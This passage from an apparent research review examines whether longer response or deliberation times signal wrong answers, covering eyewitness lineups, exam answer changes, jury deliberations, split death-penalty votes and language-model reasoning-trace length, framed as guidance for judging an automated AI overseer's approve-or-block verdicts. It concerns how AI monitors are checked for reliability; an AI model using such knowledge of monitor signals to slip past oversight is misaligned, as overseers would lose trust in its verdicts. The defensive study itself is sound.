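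Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence and Response Time as Indicators of Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, measured accuracy in several bands of response time instead of using a single boundary. They showed people a 28-second video of a man spraying graffiti, then a lineup of six faces that might or might not include him. In the 890 responses they analyzed, identifications made within 5 seconds were the most accurate, and accuracy fell as people took longer. Slower identifications were less accurate even among witnesses who expressed the same confidence.

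In 141 real Houston police lineups with recorded response times, estimated accuracy again fell as witnesses took longer. Accuracy had to be estimated because nobody knows for certain who is guilty in a real case. However, a witness who picks a filler, someone known to be innocent, has made a mistake. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect about one time in six, so the number of fillers chosen gives an estimate of how many suspects were chosen by luck. Among highly confident witnesses, those who took more than 15 seconds picked fillers more often than those who took less than 5. Less confident witnesses showed the same tendency, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

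Seale-Carlisle and colleagues conclude that police should record how long each identification takes. *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* (Amendola, Mickes and colleagues, 2025) lists several American bodies, including the Department of Justice, that already advise officers to record how confident a witness is at the first identification.

If an operator can collect either a human witness's confidence or their response time, but not both, confidence seems the better choice. In *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments that varied how well people could remember the culprit's face. Correct identifications were faster than false ones whether memory was strong or weak, but confidence was a considerably stronger guide to accuracy than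 response time.

Both signals were weaker when witnesses rejected the lineup, saying the culprit wasn't in it. This may matter for oversight, because an approval resembles a rejected lineup more than an identification. A reviewer who blocks a command has usually found a specific fault, whereas one who allows it has looked and found none. If the analogy holds, time would be least informative about approvals, which are the verdicts an operator most needs to sort by reliability.

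### Changing an answer

A judge who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake. Many students believe they should stick with their first answer on a multiple-choice exam. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) tested this belief by counting eraser marks on the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students. Of the changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another.

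They argue that the belief survives because people regret changing a right answer more than failing to correct a wrong one, so they remember those changes better. Students chose which answers to change, presumably because they had noticed a problem, and the answers they left alone might not have benefited from a second attempt. The figures therefore don't show that students should change more of their answers.

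Changing these answers raised the share that were right from 25% to 51%, so revision helped, but nearly half of the revised answers were still wrong. On an exam where students get most questions right, a revised answer is therefore more likely to be wrong than an unchanged one, even though the revision probably improved it. An operator could reasonably recheck revised verdicts without discouraging reviewers from revising.

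Rechecking only the verdicts that people revise would miss most of the misleading cases. On the 13 questions that most of Koriat's students got wrong, the first answers they kept in the second session were more likely to be wrong than those they changed.

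## What does a long jury deliberation say about the verdict?

No published study appears to have tested whether juries that deliberate longer reach wrong verdicts more often. Some researchers have timed real juries, and others have estimated how often juries err. Their findings suggest that much of what slows a jury down has little to do with how doubtful its verdict is.

### Judging a verdict when nobody knows the truth

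A psychologist who writes a quiz or stages a crime knows the right answer, but after a real trial usually nobody does, except perhaps the defendant. Spencer's *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006) also distinguishes two meanings of a correct verdict. The first is the verdict that the law requires on the available evidence, so a jury is right to acquit a guilty person when the proof is weak. The second is the verdict that an observer who knew everything would reach.

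Researchers therefore compare verdicts with a stand-in for the truth, most often the trial judge's opinion. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the Chicago Jury Project asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The table divides hung juries, which failed to agree on a verdict, evenly between conviction and acquittal.

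| Judge's opinion and jury's verdict | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges agreed with juries in 78% of the older trials and 75% of the newer ones. Agreement in the newer trials ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

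If every case has a single right verdict, a disagreement between judge and jury shows that at least one of them was wrong, but not which. Eisenberg and colleagues think most disagreements arise because judges need less evidence to convict than juries do. Kalven and Zeisel believed that jurors in close cases feel free to apply values from outside the law, a theory that Farrell and Givelber (2010) re-examine in *Liberation Reconsidered*. A jury that acquits out of sympathy may have no doubt about what the evidence proves.

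Spencer found a way to estimate accuracy without assuming the judge is always right. Suppose the judge and the jury are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². Excluding hung juries, they agreed in 77% of the newer trials, so p is 87%. The 80% agreement in the older trials gives 89%.

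These figures are probably upper limits. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so misleading testimony can fool both, and their shared errors count as agreement. The method also assumes that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries. Agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge and a jury who convicted at their usual rates without regard to the case would still agree 62% of the time. Using further assumptions, Spencer estimates that about 10% of the convictions in the newer trials were wrong, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

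Researchers who stage a mock trial can build in a right answer. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had 32 mock juries of six students hear two experts disagree about whether a chemical causes cancer. One expert relied on a sound experiment and the other on an experiment with no control group. Nineteen juries failed to side unanimously with the sound expert. But the students had only half an hour, and a jury that ran out of time counted as a failure, so the slowest juries were inaccurate by definition. The researchers instead examined what the jurors discussed, and found that juries did better when students who already favored the sound expert also talked about the experts' credentials and fees, apparently because this persuaded jurors who hadn't followed the science.

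### Close cases and complicated cases

A case can be hard because the evidence is evenly balanced or because there is a lot of it to understand. Eisenberg and colleagues had ratings of both kinds of difficulty. Judges rated the strength of the evidence for conviction from 1 to 7 before they knew the verdict, and jurors rated it afterwards.

| Evidence for conviction | Disagreements, by judge's rating | Disagreements, by jurors' average rating |
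|---|---|---|
| Medium (3 to 5) | 45 of 149 (30%) | 47 of 149 (32%) |
| Strong (6 or 7) | 16 of 113 (14%) | 5 of 97 (5%) |

Judge and jury disagreed much more often when the evidence was medium. Under Spencer's formula, jury accuracy is at most 81% when the judge rated the evidence medium and at most 92% when the judge rated it strong. The jurors' ratings seem to separate the cases better, but jurors gave them after the verdict, and people who have just voted to convict may remember the evidence as stronger than it seemed at the time.

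By contrast, the complexity of the evidence or the law explained little of the disagreement. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that Kalven and Zeisel had similarly found that judges and juries agreed as often in difficult cases as in easy ones, which suggests that juries weren't failing to understand the difficult ones.

If disagreement with the judge is a fair guide to error, deliberation time would be a useful warning only to the extent that it reflects how close the case was. Time spent working through a complicated case would mostly add noise.

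### What makes juries slow

Data on real deliberation times are scarce because courts rarely record them systematically. One exception is Multnomah County, Oregon, where researchers collected records of 1,159 trials between 1973 and 1976. Brunell, Dave and Morgan (2009) analyzed these records in *Factors Affecting the Length of Time a Jury Deliberates*, and an earlier version, *Time to Deliberate* (2007), gives the detailed figures. Juries of twelve deliberated for an average of 122 minutes and juries of six for 82, excluding the few deliberations longer than 500 minutes.

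To separate the influences on deliberation time, Brunell and colleagues estimated how each one changes the rate at which juries still deliberating reach a verdict. A rate ratio of 2 means such a jury is twice as likely to finish in the next minute, and a ratio below 1 means a longer deliberation.

| Factor | Criminal trials | Civil trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdict | 2.26 | 1.68 |
| Verdict against the defendant | 1.22 | 0.57 |
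| Each additional criminal charge | 0.64 | – |
| Crime against a person, such as assault | 0.66 | – |
| Each additional potential juror excused | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Twelve jurors instead of six | 0.94 (could be chance) | 0.72 (could be chance) |

One measure of a criminal trial's complexity is the number of charges. A jury with five charges has five decisions to make, so it may take hours even if each decision is easy. Similarly, an automated overseer may write a long trace about a command that deletes five folders even if it isn't uncertain about any of them.

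Juries also deliberated longer when the lawyers and judge had excused more potential jurors before the trial. Brunell and colleagues suspect that this happens in hard-fought trials with well-prepared lawyers on both sides. They also suggest that lawyers may tend to remove people with firm opinions or leadership skills, which leaves a jury that is slower to reach a verdict. A long deliberation would be a sign of a close case under the first explanation, but under the second it would reflect who was on the jury.

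Jury size had no clear effect on deliberation time after adjustment for the other factors, despite the 40-minute gap in the raw averages. The share of men on the jury and the jurors' previous experience also had no clear effect.

In Oregon, unanimous verdicts took an average of 91 minutes and split verdicts took 133. The state accepted a verdict from ten of the twelve jurors in everything except capital murder cases. A jury that split 10 to 2 could stop there, so most unanimous juries had probably agreed from the start. In a court that requires unanimity, a long deliberation could also end in a unanimous vote, and the final count would no longer show the earlier disagreement.

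*Predicting the length of jury deliberations* (2017) examined 144 federal criminal trials in the Eastern District of Texas over six years. Juries again deliberated longer when there were more charges, and also when the trial was long or more time had passed between the offense and the indictment. Deliberations about economic crimes were shorter, which is a little surprising if fraud cases are complicated. The sample is small and the study exploratory, so this last result may not hold elsewhere.

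Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017), in *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, compared civil trials in several states and found that average deliberation time grows with the square root of trial length. If one trial is four times as long as another, its jury will deliberate about twice as long on average. Anyone using deliberation time as a warning would therefore have to compare each jury with others that sat through trials of similar length.

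Deliberation time does carry some information about disagreement among the jurors. In the same civil trials, deliberations were shortest when all jurors ended up on one side and longest when roughly 60% to 70% did, just short of the three-quarters majority that a verdict required in Oregon and California. But a court can count the final vote directly, so time is useful only if it adds information that the vote doesn't provide.

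### Most of the time goes on persuading a minority

Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct the first vote in the jury room. The verdict that most jurors favored on the first ballot became the jury's verdict more than 90% of the time. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 45 years of research, calls this result one of the most robust in the field.

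Waters and Hans found a similar pattern in *A Jury of One*, which uses questionnaires from jurors in 367 trials, from the same four places and years as the newer comparison of judges and juries. When a large majority, such as eight of twelve, agreed on the first ballot, the jury usually reached the verdict they favored, convicting in 89% of cases where they voted to convict and acquitting in 87% where they voted to acquit. Juries that began almost evenly split were more likely to hang, though 80% still reached a verdict.

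If nine jurors vote guilty at the start and the jury convicts four hours later, the four hours mostly measure how long the other three held out. The verdict may have been settled before deliberation began, much as a reasoning model can keep writing for hundreds of tokens after it has settled on an answer. The first ballot would be a better sign of a close case than the total time, and it is available sooner. But nobody has shown that it separates right verdicts from wrong ones either, and a lopsided first vote could come from evidence that misled nearly every juror.

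Individual jurors changed their minds more often than the verdicts changed. Of the jurors Waters and Hans surveyed, 62% changed their minds at least once, and 24% did so during deliberation. Afterwards, 38% of juries still had at least one member who would have reached a different verdict alone. Waters and Hans acknowledge that some of these jurors may have been reporting their views from before deliberation, but the final vote probably still hides some disagreement.

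Nobody records each change of opinion in a real jury room, so Burghardt and colleagues tried to infer the process from final votes and deliberation times. In their model, each juror begins on one side. Every simulated minute, one randomly chosen juror may reconsider. A juror who reconsiders usually adopts the majority's opinion ("herding"). Jurors become less willing to reconsider the longer they have held their current opinion ("stubbornness"). The jury can stop at any minute, but is more likely to stop once enough jurors agree for a verdict.

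This model fitted the records better than versions without herding or stubbornness and, in nearly all the data sets, better than models in which jurors decide independently. If jurors do herd, the last few votes for a verdict add less evidence than the first few. The same problem can also affect panels of AI judges. However, the evidence for herding is indirect, and Burghardt and colleagues accept that other models might fit the data equally well. Their model also can't show whether a juror who joined the majority had heard a good argument or had given in.

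### Nobody has tied time to accuracy

None of these studies compares deliberation time with whether the verdict was correct. Brunell and colleagues call deliberation time "an important correlate of trial accuracy" in their abstract, but they measured only time and its causes. Burghardt and colleagues leave open whether herding and stubbornness help or harm a jury's judgment. Devine, Buddenbaum and colleagues (2007) came closer in *Deliberation Quality*. They surveyed participants in 179 Indiana criminal trials about how well the jury had deliberated, but they related the answers to what the jury decided, not to whether it was right.

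Researchers could partly test this by recording deliberation times alongside the judge's opinion. If judges disagreed more often with slow juries than with fast ones, after allowing for the number of charges and the length of the trial, a long deliberation would at least be a sign of a close case.

Each jury decides a single case, so researchers can't compare its deliberation time with its time on other cases. Pooling careful juries with hasty ones could hide or reverse any link between deliberation time and error, as pooling different judges does in the drift-diffusion model. An operator can avoid this problem by timing the same overseer on thousands of cases.

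### Why a court may refuse to treat length as doubt

Appeal judges sometimes have to decide what a long deliberation means. An appeal court won't normally overturn a conviction because of a mistake at trial unless the mistake could have changed the result, which is more likely if the case was close. Defendants therefore have a reason to argue that a long deliberation shows the jury had doubts.

In *People v. Walker* (1995), Tony Walker argued to the California Court of Appeal that his jury's long deliberation and its questions showed that the case was closely balanced. The jury had convicted him of robbing a man in the victim's apartment. Walker's fingerprint was on the man's strongbox, and he claimed to have touched the box on an earlier visit. The trial judge had excluded testimony from the apartment manager about people who often visited the victim. The jury heard about two and a half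 hours of evidence and deliberated for about six and a half. During that time, it asked to hear testimony again and asked how long it should deliberate before concluding that it was hung.

The court disagreed. The jurors had spent part of the time rehearing the testimony of three witnesses, and the court assumed that they had also reviewed their instructions. They had asked about a hung jury very early, in a list of housekeeping questions that included what time to start on Friday. The court concluded that the length could reflect the jury's "conscientious performance of its civic duty" as easily as difficulty in deciding, and that inferring a close case from it would be "sheer speculation".

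The *Walker* opinion acknowledges that California's Supreme Court has sometimes inferred a close case from a long deliberation. In *People v. Woodard* (1979), that court pointed to nearly six hours of deliberation together with sharply conflicting evidence. But *What is the impact of a jury's deliberation*, a page from the legal research service Alexi, quotes a 2015 decision, *People v. Barrios*, that still relied on the reasoning in *Walker*. The jurors in *Barrios* had asked to hear testimony again and to see a video, and the court considered the evidence of guilt overwhelming.

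When courts did find that a jury had difficulty, they usually had more evidence of it than a long deliberation. In one case that Walker cited, the jury had told the judge that it couldn't reach a verdict. In another, jurors had asked for further instructions about the defendant's intent, which was the issue that the excluded evidence concerned. These signs connect the delay to a particular doubt. An operator who can read an overseer's trace could likewise tell whether the overseer was rereading a long script or struggling to decide whether the user had authorized it.

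### Split votes and wrongful death sentences

Exonerations are a better proxy for the truth than a judge's opinion, because they identify particular convictions as wrong. Researchers have compared them with jurors' votes rather than with deliberation times. Florida, Alabama and Delaware have all let judges impose a death sentence when some jurors, or in some cases most, had voted for life imprisonment. Delaware stopped in 2016, but Alabama still accepts split votes for death, and Florida has done so again since 2023. In 2020, the Death Penalty Information Center's *Exoneration Data Suggests Non-Unanimous Death-Sentencing Statutes Heighten Risk of Wrongful Convictions* examined death-row exonerations in those states. At least one juror had voted for life in 28 of the 30 cases (93%) where the Center knew the votes.

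A dissenting vote is a weaker warning than this suggests, because dissent was common in these states anyway. The Center also reports that more than three quarters of their death sentences in the first six years of the 2010s followed split votes. The likelihood ratio is the share of errors that have a warning sign divided by the share of sound verdicts that have it, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the sign was useless. If we use all death sentences as a rough substitute for the sound ones, the ratio is 93% divided by 75%, or about 1.2.

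To turn this into a probability, one also needs to know how common wrongful convictions are. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence and the Death Penalty* cites a 2014 estimate that at least 4.1% of the people who received a death sentence in the United States between 1973 and 2004 were innocent. If the same rate applied in the three states, 1,000 death sentences would look like this:

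| | At least one vote for life | Unanimous for death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful convictions | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| Other convictions | 712 | 247 | 959 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

A vote for life raises the chance of a wrongful conviction from 4.1% to 5.1%. As a signal of error, it has an AUROC of about 0.59. Rechecking every case with a vote for life would find 38 of the 41 errors, but it would mean reviewing 750 cases, and a random 750 would include about 31 errors. A unanimous vote for death is more informative, since it lowers the chance to about 1%. But that figure depends on just two exonerations in unanimous cases, so a few more would change it considerably.

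The two percentages also come from different periods. Juries convicted the exonerated people between 1974 and 2014, while the comparison group dates only from the early 2010s. Florida allows a better match because its comparison group covers several decades, although it excludes people who had already left death row. At least one juror had voted for life in 22 of the state's 24 exonerations with known votes, or 92%. The Tampa Bay Times' *Only in Florida* counted 389 people on the state's death row, of whom 77 had unanimous juries and 22 had waived a jury. The other 290 had split juries, which is 79% of the 367 jury cases. The likelihood ratio is again about 1.2.

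Exonerations may not represent all wrongful convictions either. In the 2014 study, only 1.6% of people with death sentences had been exonerated, well under half the estimated share who were innocent. If a split vote encourages lawyers to take up a case, split votes would be more common among exonerations than among undiscovered wrongful convictions.

These votes are also hard to interpret as doubt about guilt, because the jurors were voting on the sentence after the jury had already found the defendant guilty. A juror who is certain of the defendant's guilt may vote for life out of mercy. Others may have what lawyers call residual doubt, which the Death Penalty Information Center describes as a state of mind between "beyond a reasonable doubt" and absolute certainty. The Center cites two lawyers, Patrick Mulvaney and Katherine Chamblee, who think residual doubt may explain why cases in which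 the judge overrode a jury's recommendation of life made up less than a quarter of Alabama's death sentences but half of its death-row exonerations. The likelihood ratio there would be at least 2, so a majority for life may be a stronger warning than a single dissenting vote, but the state had only six exonerations, and three of them were override cases.

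## Do language models reason for longer when they are wrong?

Most language models tested so far write longer reasoning traces when they are wrong than when they are right, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Length identifies wrong answers very well in competition mathematics but only moderately well on multiple-choice questions, where it is sometimes barely better than guessing. All of these results come from models answering questions themselves.

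### Length against stated confidence

Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and two with 7 billion. All six began as versions of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and learned to reason through further training. The researchers could therefore measure how well length signaled uncertainty before and after that training.

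The questions came from ten datasets, with 1,000 from each. Eight datasets were multiple choice. In one of these, the question was whether a person described in the US census earned more than a certain amount, and the rest covered medicine, science and general knowledge. The other two datasets had trivia questions with short free answers. Each model also gave its confidence in one of three formats: a phrase such as "highly likely", a number from 0 to 100, or a number for each of its five best guesses. The table gives AUROCs for the larger models, averaged over the ten datasets and the three confidence formats.

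| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (before reasoning training) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| iw-SFT | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| R1-Distill | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

In the reasoning models, length did about as well as asking the model how sure it was. It also worked about equally well when the prompt asked only for an answer and never mentioned confidence. These results are averages, and scores varied widely by dataset. Length scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on TriviaQA, one of the two free-answer datasets, but only between 0.55 and 0.64 on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level questions.

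To combine the two signals, the researchers rescaled each to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, then added them, counting shorter traces as more confident. An operator could do the same with a batch of past traces, without knowing which verdicts were right. The sum did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and on average it beat the better signal by about 0.03. Combining the signals helps because they overlap only partly. Among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, those with longer traces were still wrong more often. Similarly, children's answer times improved predictions that already used their confidence.

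Adding a poor signal to a better one doesn't always help. When the smaller model OpenThinker3-7B stated its confidence in phrases, that confidence scored only 0.56. The length of its reasoning scored 0.65 alone and 0.64 when added to the stated confidence.

### Does the training method create the signal?

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training models to reason, could make wrong answers longer as a side effect. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. But GRPO also divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length. If two wrong answers each get a penalty of 1, and one has 500 tokens and the other 2,000, each token is penalized by 0.002 in the short answer and 0.0005 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and encourages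 short right answers more than long ones. If this fully explained why wrong answers are longer, the length of a model's reasoning would reflect how GRPO scales rewards and penalties more than it reflects the model's doubt.

Devic and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems, once with GRPO and once with a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. Averaged over the ten datasets, the AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO, so length became a better signal even without the bias.

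But both gains are small compared with the rise from 0.60 to about 0.7 in the larger models. Three of those models learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth, Skywork-OR1, is a further-trained version of one of the three. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, so all four could have inherited some of GRPO's bias. The experiment shows that the signal can arise without the bias, but the bias may still have contributed to the larger gains.

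Devic and colleagues favor the explanation that long traces contain more forking tokens, such as "maybe" and "alternatively". In two of the reasoning models, the number of forking tokens had a median correlation with length of more than 0.8. For OpenThinker2, counting forking tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for length. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.72, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

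This doesn't show whether the model writes more because it keeps reaching forks or reaches more forks because it writes more. A later study by Asaad Althoubi found that counts of hedging words predict errors mainly because they are a proxy for length.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The paper mainly studies whether a model's wrong answers tend to coincide, but its design also suits a study of length because Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using the same weights (learned parameters). If length predicts errors better with reasoning switched on, the cause can't be a difference in model size, training data or family.

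He tested eight models, counting two Qwen3 models twice because he ran each in both modes. The other four were two Olmo-3 models that always reason and two Gemma-3 models that had no reasoning training. Each of the eight gave eight answers to each of 1,171 problems, for a total of 74,944 answers. Three of the five benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) contain math problems with open-ended answers. The other two are multiple choice, with four options per question on the science test GPQA-Diamond and ten on the broader MMLU-Pro.

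On MATH-500, length was an excellent signal for all eight:

| Model | Reasoning | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | never trained | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | on | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | never trained | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | on | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 |

The average score was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The best score came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the signal, and he counts that prediction as failed.

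Models without a separate reasoning trace still write out their working on mathematics problems, so their answers can also vary in length. Gemma-3-27B averaged 771 tokens on MATH-500, and Qwen3-8B averaged 1,200 with reasoning off and 5,251 with it on. An operator could therefore measure length even if the overseer isn't a reasoning model, as long as it explains its verdict step by step.

The two Qwen3 pairs slightly support the prediction that failed. In both, length was a slightly better signal with reasoning on, by 0.030 in the smaller model and 0.011 in the larger. Two pairs are too few to tell whether the difference is real. They also can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the Qwen3 models have had that training even when reasoning is switched off. Only the Gemma models allow that comparison, but they differ from the others in many other ways. Still, one model scores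 0.929 without any reasoning training, so a strong length signal doesn't require it.

Length was a weaker signal than agreement in this study, but it took far less compute. With reasoning on, agreement among the eight answers scored 0.918 and 0.939 on MATH-500 for the two Qwen3 models, while length scored 0.868 and 0.865. Althoubi also combined six signals, including length and agreement. On the four benchmarks he hadn't used to fit the combination, it did no better on average than agreement alone. Length seems to add more when combined with a model's stated confidence than when combined with agreement.

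### Why the answer format matters

The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics benchmarks, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice ones. Althoubi argues that this difference reconciles his results with the earlier ones. Devic and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice and knowledge questions, and their averages fall within his multiple-choice range, though their best multiple-choice results reach 0.83, slightly above it.

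Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions with four options each, knows the answer to 467 and guesses the other 533. About 133 of the guesses will be right, so the model scores 60%. A signal can separate the answers the model knew from its guesses, but not the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so even a signal that identified every guess would have an AUROC of only 0.89. Open-ended mathematics has no such ceiling because a guess is almost never right.

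Lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, though. They matter much less on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options. Althoubi's formula puts the ceiling there at 0.98 or higher for every model, but length never scored above 0.80.

Althoubi's main explanation is that the length of a model's reasoning can signal error only when questions vary in how much working they need. Some mathematics problems take a few lines and harder ones take pages. A model asked which drug treats a disease may have little to work out, whether or not it knows the answer.

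This is plausible, but his data can't fully separate the effect of answer format from that of subject, because all of his open-ended benchmarks are mathematics, while the multiple-choice ones cover science and other subjects. The multiple-choice answers weren't short either, since all eight models wrote more on average for GPQA-Diamond than for MATH-500. The two free-answer trivia datasets from the earlier study help check this, because they have an open format but need no calculation. Length averaged 0.79 and 0.71 on them for the four larger reasoning models, compared with 0.71 on the eight multiple-choice datasets. An open format may help somewhat, but the very high scores have so far come only from mathematics.

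Both papers' findings can then hold for their own data. A model without reasoning training answers a trivia question in a sentence or two whether it is sure or not, so the length of its answer carries little information about its uncertainty. Reasoning training may make the length vary more. On a mathematics problem, even a model without that training has to write out the steps, so length is already informative.

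The multiple-choice results are probably the better guide for oversight, since "allow or block" has two options. The census dataset is the closest in format, because the model could only answer that a person's income was above or below a threshold. On that dataset, reasoning length averaged 0.63 and stated confidence averaged 0.68. But two people with the same description can have different incomes, which limits how well any signal can perform on it, and deciding whether a command is safe may take more reasoning than guessing an income.

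The AUROC of length also fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220, when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks combined. In six models this was the largest fall among the four signals he compared, and in the other two it was within 0.003 of the largest. Much of this is probably the format effect again, because about three quarters of the problems in the combined set are multiple choice. On AMC, which is open-ended mathematics like MATH-500, length reached an AUROC of 0.965, the highest in the study. A length signal measured on one kind of case is still likely to be weaker on another, and a fixed cutoff may fail even where length still ranks cases well.

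### Graders that dislike long answers

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need a grader to mark which answers are wrong. If the grader makes more mistakes on long answers, length can seem to predict the model's errors when it actually predicts the grader's.

Suppose a model gives 500 short and 500 long answers, and 80% of each group are correct. Length then doesn't predict errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader wrongly rejects a fifth of the correct long answers, perhaps because it can't find their conclusions. It accepts 400 short answers but only 320 long ones, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.60.

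Santilli and colleagues (2025), whose work Althoubi cites, found that the number of tokens looked like a competitive signal of error when they graded answers by how closely the wording matched a reference answer. Token count ranked last when they used a grader that was insensitive to length.

Althoubi mostly avoids the problem by checking whether the final number or option letter matches exactly. However, he counts a multiple-choice answer as wrong if it doesn't correspond to any of the options. Gemma-3-12B gave such answers 7% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, for example by giving a calculated value instead of a letter. These answers tended to be longer, so his multiple-choice figures for the Gemma models are probably a little too high. The mathematics results aren't affected.

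Devic and colleagues used a language model as the grader, which is riskier in principle. Their prompts asked for a concise final answer, and most of their questions had a fixed set of options, so the grader probably couldn't penalize length much. It could have penalized length more on the two trivia datasets, one of which produced their highest scores.

Token limits can have a similar effect. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers has written a very long trace, and a grader will usually count the missing answer as wrong. Devic and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Althoubi allowed 32,768, but his reasoning models still hit the limit in 8% to 11% of attempts at the difficult AIME problems. An operator doesn't need a signal to notice that an overseer never gave a verdict, so these cases make length look more useful than it is. *U-Space* left out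 every answer that was cut off or unreadable, which makes its results a cleaner test.

### How much longer are the wrong traces?

*U-Space* tested three newer models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the median reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. These ratios combine all three models, which could exaggerate them. Magistral was right 65% of the time and the other two about 79%, so if Magistral also tended to write more, part of the gap in length would come from differences between the models.

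Even so, the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped heavily. Length had an average AUROC of 0.69 when measured separately for each model and benchmark. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the right one would have the longer trace about 31% of the time. Length still did as well as some signals that take much more compute. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, scored 0.68.

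The researchers also sorted traces into ten groups by length and measured each signal within the groups. The score for length fell to 0.52, because the traces being compared were now about equally long. Other signals' scores fell far less; the score for the model's average uncertainty about its next token, for example, went from 0.67 to 0.66. An operator who can see token probabilities could therefore learn something from them beyond what they could learn from length.

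*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal reasoning, found smaller gaps and one exception. It tested five reasoning models on simplified trade secret disputes. In one task, the model was given a current case, an earlier case and one difference between them, such as a missing confidentiality agreement. It had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasize the difference and whether the other side could downplay it. In a harder task, it had to find every difference that a lawyer could emphasize and the other side couldn't downplay. A rule-based program determined the correct answers, so an answer's length couldn't affect its grade.

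| Model | Single difference: right | Extra tokens when wrong | All differences: right | Extra tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 45% | 23% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | −1% | 22% | −6% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 79% | 18% | 34% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 19% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 3% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on wrong answers to the easier task than on right ones (an average of 4,456 versus 3,081). However, only about 20 of its 253 answers were wrong, so a few very long traces could account for much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no gap. Trace length would therefore not help an operator detect wrong answers from either Gemini model.

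Reasoning still improved the answers overall. On the easier task, the version of Qwen3 that reasons was right in 79% of cases, compared with 30% for a version that does not.

### Difficulty or error?

Long traces could go with wrong answers simply because hard questions cause both, as in the simplest drift-diffusion model.

*U-Space* varies the length of the reasoning trace while keeping the question fixed. The researchers had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is, without reasoning. They then inserted a count ("1, 2, 3" and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens where the reasoning would go, and checked that the model would still give the same answer. The padding did not affect whether the answers were right, but judging by trace length would have made "white" seem an extremely doubtful answer to the snow question. Signals that sum uncertainty over all tokens also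 rose with the padding, while those that average it fell. The experiment covers one model and a very artificial kind of filler, but it establishes that length is informative only when it results from the model's own work on the question.

Devic and colleagues held difficulty constant by calculating the AUROC of length separately at each difficulty level, using OpenThinker2's answers to their 10,000 rated mathematics problems. Length did better than chance at every level, including the hardest, and they conclude that length reflects more than difficulty.

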